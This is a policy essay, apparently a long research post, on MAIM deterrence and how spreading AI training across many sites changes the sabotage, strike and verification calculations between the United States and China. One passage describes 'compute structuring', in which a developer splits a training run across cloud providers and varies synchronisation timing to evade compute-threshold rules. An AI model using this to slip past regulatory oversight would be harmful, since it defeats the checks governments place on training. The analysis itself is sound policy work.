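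Moving a training run is realistic for an operator with a stored checkpoint and a second suitable cluster. Rebuilding a damaged site is much slower, judging by Amazon's sites in the Gulf. Wildeford and Delaney also write that AI development increasingly does not need centralized locations. That goes too far for frontier models, since the large American runs with published details seem to have used buildings close together.

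In March 2025 Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, researchers at RAND, an American research organization that advises the US government, raised a related objection. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, they questioned whether states could credibly threaten such attacks. Mazarr later summed up their reasoning in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, writing that neither the United States nor China could hit "hundreds of AI-related targets" in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

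Mazarr does not say what he counts as a target. The strike-delay model assumes several dozen targets for a serious one-time attack, and Epoch AI's survey in August 2026 covered 75 sites on three continents. "Hundreds" therefore looks high for the data centers that matter most today. It would better fit a country that had already dispersed its chips, or an attack that also covered laboratories, power supplies and chip plants.

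The RAND researchers also argued that a credible threat might not deter anyone, because a state that gives in loses its AI program, which is also what it would lose in an attack. Dispersal strengthens this argument. Suppose a state values its program at 100 and expects an attack to destroy 90% of that value. It would lose 100 by giving in and 90 by being attacked, so it does slightly better by continuing. If dispersal means an attack would destroy only 40%, continuing is clearly better. The calculation changes if the rival offers to slow its own program in return, because giving in then also removes a danger to the state. Delaney thinks China would probably make such an offer.

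### The defense of MAIM

Hendrycks and Khoja answered the critics in September 2025. They object to judging MAIM by the standards of nuclear deterrence, which depends on retaliation after an attack. Under MAIM, states disrupt a project before it becomes dangerous, and Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American efforts to hold back Iran's nuclear program. They aim to delay a destabilizing superintelligence for some years, until states can agree on a more stable, verifiable arrangement.

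By that standard, a delay is a success. In the strike-delay model, extensive attacks would set a project back by an estimated one to five years. That would disappoint MIRI, which asks whether sabotage can stop a project, but it might satisfy Hendrycks and Khoja. The two sides disagree more about whether a few years are worth the risk of war than about what strikes would do. Dispersal still matters to Hendrycks and Khoja, because a run that survived the first attacks would leave less time to negotiate.

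Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that a state would need years and a lot of effort to defend its projects against every kind of sabotage, and would fall behind in the meantime. The evidence on multi-site training supports this only in part. Building the network takes years, but China Telecom's trials lost little speed to distance, and the links would cost little compared with the data centers. Putting a gigawatt of chips underground would be much harder, as they say, but spreading the chips out is cheaper than the protection they describe.

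They argue next that if a state hardens its AI projects and refuses inspections despite repeated warnings, its rivals have good evidence that it is making a bid for dominance. Dispersal is weaker evidence because companies have ordinary reasons for it. American developers link sites to get enough electricity, and Chinese operators do so to use scattered chips. A government that wanted protection could build the same network and give the same reasons, and a rival could mistake an ordinary commercial network for preparation for a race.

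In a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's article, Khoja concedes their point that a state could undermine MAIM by hardening its computing power and dispersing it as much as possible, or by concealing its progress so that attackers have less confidence of success. He thinks limited visibility and doubts about whether attacks would succeed are not yet serious problems, because security is poor and there are few frontier data centers, but that states will eventually have to deal with them.

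### What the sites still have in common

A run on 25 sites may be less spread out than it looks, because all the sites depend on the same few chip plants and run the same training software. They also need electricity, links to each other and staff the operator can trust.

In an example with invented numbers, a training run can continue as long as at least half of its sites are working. An attacker has a 20% chance of disabling each site, independently, and there is also a 5% chance that a shared failure will stop every site.

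| Sites | Chance that the run stops if nothing is shared | Chance that it stops with the shared weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 24% |
| 10 | 0.6% | 5.6% |
| 20 | 0.06% | 5.1% |

Going from one site to ten greatly reduces both risks. Going from ten to twenty makes the first risk about eleven times smaller but barely changes the second. After the first few sites, an operator gains more by removing shared weaknesses than by adding sites.

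Kryś and colleagues stress that low-communication training changes how developers can use chips but does not reduce the number they need. They expect export controls to remain useful and suggest extending them to memory speed and the connections between chips inside a server. Low-communication methods relax the requirements on links between sites, so the hardware inside each site matters relatively more. China can do little in the short term about its dependence on imported chips. But interrupting the supply does not stop a run already under way on installed chips, so this pressure works slowly.

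American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) mentions both power disruptions and physical attack as dangers to American AI infrastructure. Power is easier to duplicate than chip supply. In Epoch AI's ten-gigawatt design, 23 power plants supply the sites, so the loss of one plant affects one site. A wider grid failure could still affect many sites unless each could run on its own plant. According to *AI Sovereignty* (2026), a rival could also use information campaigns to increase local resentment of data centers and the electricity and water projects that serve them. A dispersed program has to win over more communities but depends less on any one of them.

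The trials provide good evidence that duplicating links works. China Telecom rerouted traffic quickly enough for training to continue. A complete second network for Epoch AI's design, on different routes, might cost another $4 billion, less than 2% of the $240 billion for data centers and chips. Low-communication training could be a further backup, although no one has published a test of switching to it mid-run.

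Adding sites does not make sabotage through software or insiders harder, and may make it easier. An operator normally uses the same training software at every site. In data parallelism, every site also contributes to the shared update, so an error at one can affect every copy of the model. More sites also mean more people with access. If each site had an independent 2% chance of hiding a successful saboteur, the chance of at least one among 25 sites would be about 40%.

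This kind of sabotage usually does less lasting damage, though. MIRI points out that developers watch a model's performance closely during pretraining and can return to a saved version if something goes wrong. The operator loses time but keeps the chips. Delaney adds that an attacker might claim to have tampered with a model so that the other side could not trust it for military work. Even a false claim could have an effect, and the number of training sites would make no difference.

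Cyberattacks that destroy hardware would be more serious. MIRI's example is Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear program but probably affected only about 11% of those it could have reached. MIRI expects even less complete results against AI chips of different designs that belong to different organizations, because owners could notice the attack and switch off their machines. China's "few, mixed and scattered" chips would be well protected in this respect. But for a large training run, developers prefer identical chips and one set of software under one operator, which is also the arrangement in which a single fault can spread furthest.

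### Whether a rival could find the sites

Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist at Virginia Commonwealth University, thinks the main weakness of MAIM is observation. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Arnold, 2025) describes how a state could overlook a rival's breakthrough, or mistake harmless activity for one and attack without cause. In his example of a false alarm, China stockpiles advanced chips for a national cloud-computing program, and American officials conclude that it is racing ahead. China's actual plans for a nationwide computing network resemble this example.

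Arnold also expects development to happen in many laboratories, some with many sites, which would stretch intelligence services. The MAIM proposal relies on AI-assisted inspection to deal with this in the distant future. Arnold objects that the tools do not exist and might not exist before AI has passed a critical point. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, whether or not states adopt MAIM. That is fair, but poor visibility is a bigger problem for a strategy that depends on knowing when and where to act.

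A rival that finds a single large training site learns both that the project exists and where to strike to stop it. Dispersing the training across many sites makes it harder to find enough targets, but may not hide the project. Suppose that a country trains a model at 25 small sites, and a rival has an independent 20% chance of identifying each one. The rival would find five on average and has a 99.6% chance of finding at least one. It will therefore probably learn that the project exists, which is enough to make a diplomatic protest or demand an inspection. But if it has to disable 21 of the 25 sites to stop the run, it has practically no chance of finding enough of them.

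An attacker could also find sites through the links between them. Ordinary data parallelism for a trillion-parameter model takes about 80 wavelengths between two sites. A project of that size requires permits, construction crews and large orders of optical equipment, and each cable can be followed to another site. Low-communication training leaves fewer visible signs. With Google DeepMind's streaming method, the same model needs less than a fifth of one wavelength, and that traffic could share existing cables.

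An operator therefore has to choose between speed and concealment. The method that best preserves the model's quality needs the most conspicuous network. The easiest method to hide has worked well in tests, but those tests used only a few copies of the model. Hiding 100 small sites would take a large network or many copies, unless the operator trained fewer copies and split each across several sites.

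Kryś and colleagues discuss a related problem for governments that regulate their own companies. Some rules apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computation. A developer could evade them by dividing a run among several cloud providers so that each sees only a small job. They call this compute structuring. Providers might detect it from the amount of data their customers exchange and the internet addresses involved, but only if they shared that information. A developer could also hide the pattern of these exchanges. INTELLECT-1 synchronized only every 38 minutes, and its operators could have varied the interval.

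These detection methods require access to the providers' records. The Chinese government could demand those records from Chinese companies, but a foreign government could not without an agreement granting that right.

### Stopping a run by agreement

Kryś and colleagues call the ability to stop the training or use of a dangerous model "shutdownability". Multi-site training preserves it, unlike fully decentralized training, because a government can order the one operator to stop every site. Dispersal by a single operator therefore weakens a foreign threat to strike much more than the ability to carry out an agreed halt.

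Verification would still be harder, because inspectors would have to visit more places and failure-tolerant training can continue after a partial halt. If a state stopped seven of eight equal sites and concealed the last one, the run could continue at an eighth of its speed. The other side might find that slow enough to accept, but over several years better training methods could make a small remaining site more dangerous.

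Some defenders of MAIM want to keep AI development concentrated so that it stays vulnerable to attack. In his comment on Wildeford and Delaney, Khoja suggests that states that prefer the stability of mutual vulnerability might agree to centralize their computing power even when technology no longer requires it. They could also report how much they have, where it is and what it is used for, and promise not to harden it in certain ways. He thinks a state could impose some of these conditions alone, for example by threatening to attack a large underground data center during construction, but that others would need both sides to agree.

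Delaney shows that this conflicts directly with other goals. For people who prefer MAIM, he lists measures such as building data centers in remote places, where sabotage would kill fewer people, and keeping security below the highest level so that rivals can see what is going on. For people who would rather see the United States race ahead, he recommends hardening data centers and investing in distributed training. Research on low-communication methods, which Khoja's plan treats as a danger, is insurance in this second list.

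An agreement to keep training concentrated would require the least sacrifice now, because leading developers still prefer one large campus and Chinese policy encourages very large clusters. It would require more if American companies could no longer find enough electricity in one place, because they would have to give up growth that their rivals might still achieve. China may have less trouble powering a single huge site, so the same rule could burden the United States more.

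Both sides would also need to detect undeclared sites, which is the same intelligence problem again. Counting chips might be easier than searching for buildings. Inspectors would have reason to look further if they knew roughly how many advanced chips a country had and found far fewer at the declared sites. The MAIM proposal includes technology for verifying where chips are, which could serve this purpose. For China, the count would have to include domestically made and smuggled chips, so a large uncertainty would remain.

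MIRI proposes moving the red line to an earlier stage, such as the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centers. A limit on concentration gives developers a reason to split their chips among sites that each stay below it, which is compute structuring on a national scale. A limit on production avoids this problem because few factories can make the most advanced chips, and their owners can't easily split those factories into small workshops. But it would also stop harmless uses of AI, and MIRI accepts that this would delay some benefits of advanced AI.

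The hardest question for any such agreement is why a state would choose to remain easy to attack. The state would have to trust that its rival would strike only in response to a real bid for superintelligence, and the false alarms Arnold describes give it reason to doubt this. It would also have to expect the rival to keep its own computing power equally exposed.

### Protection as an alternative to threats

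Since late 2025 several writers, most of them connected with RAND, have recommended the opposite policy. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller sets out three ways to avert attacks on AI projects. A state can make attacks unlikely to succeed by hardening and concealing its facilities and making them more resilient, an approach that includes dispersal. It can threaten retaliation, or offer transparency and shared technology so that rivals have less reason to attack.

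Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, develop the idea into a strategy for the United States. They want a more resilient AI industry and better defenses against AI-enabled weapons, rather than an attempt to win the race or limit its speed. In March, days after the first Iranian strikes on Amazon's facilities, Amoah, Bazilian and Matisek (2026) urged governments in *When the Cloud Becomes a Target* to spread data centers geographically and treat them as critical infrastructure.

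Mazarr gives the fullest argument that protection would make the world calmer. He says nuclear peace during the Cold War depended on neither side being able to destroy the other's weapons in a first strike. MAIM, by contrast, makes first strikes part of the system. Mazarr would have the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and back up the promise by hiding, dispersing and defending their own.

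The comparison with nuclear weapons is imperfect. A missile that survives a first strike deters attack because its owner can retaliate with it, while a training run that survives only continues the race. Hendrycks and Khoja expect a hidden and heavily protected race to cause panic, and they believe that AI systems that design their successors could create an overwhelming lead within months or a few years. Mazarr is less worried because he thinks superintelligence will emerge gradually and unevenly, so no single run will give its owner control over everyone else. If he is right about the pace, a state loses little when it can no longer stop a rival's run, but if Hendrycks and Khoja are right, it loses its best chance to prevent a disaster.

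Mazarr also wants the United States to learn as much as possible about Chinese progress while concealing parts of its own AI infrastructure. If China concealed its infrastructure too, each country would be safer from attack but less certain about what the other was doing. The RAND researchers warned in 2025 that this kind of uncertainty under MAIM could produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

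### How dispersal changes a crisis

The steps of sabotage in MAIM form an escalation ladder, which gives a rival time to back down. Dispersal does little to prevent covert sabotage through software or insiders, which works about as well against 25 sites as against one. But a physical strike on one or two data centers, which might have ended a concentrated run, would achieve little against a dispersed one. To stop a dispersed run by force, an attacker would have to hit many places across the country, possibly including power supplies and communications that civilians use. That would be hard to present as a limited action against one AI project.

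*Against racing to AGI* (2025) contains a similar warning that if frontier projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence would rest on the threat of missile attacks alone, and the situation would be "dangerously unstable". Dispersal alone would not create this situation, because it gives little protection against software sabotage. But if a state combined dispersal with strong cybersecurity, its rivals would have to either accept the project or start a major war.

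Many leaders would tolerate a rival's dispersed AI project rather than attack it. The United States has suggested that it might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and Wildeford and Delaney think such warnings could deter China from sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja cite the same position to show that threats can work without precise red lines. A state that fears nuclear retaliation for one attack has more to fear from carrying out fifty, so a longer list of targets gives a cautious attacker a reason not to begin.

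A determined attacker might instead strike early, because dispersal takes years and the attacker can watch it happen. Suppose that a country has five large sites, adds five more each year, and can continue a training run unless every site is disabled. If each strike has a 90% chance of success, the attacker has a 59% chance of stopping the run today, 35% after one year and 12% after three. A government that expected to need a strike eventually would therefore have a reason to launch it now, even on weak evidence.

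Arnold describes how each side, fearing that the other would attack if it seemed close to superintelligence, might decide to attack first. A dispersal program could create the same pressure earlier, because the rival would have to decide whether to attack before the new sites were ready. The danger would be greatest during construction, when the program was visible but did not yet offer much protection. A state could reduce this danger by linking sites gradually for ordinary commercial reasons, as Chinese operators are already doing, or by combining dispersal with inspections.

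The two sides' beliefs may matter more than what would happen in an attack. Mueller, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, stresses that leaders act on their expectations about a technology even when they are wrong. No one has shown that a frontier training run can survive the loss of a site. A government that trusted its engineers' announcements of 98% efficiency might feel safe enough to race, while a rival that knew the best-documented of those results came from 24 chips might still expect an attack to succeed.
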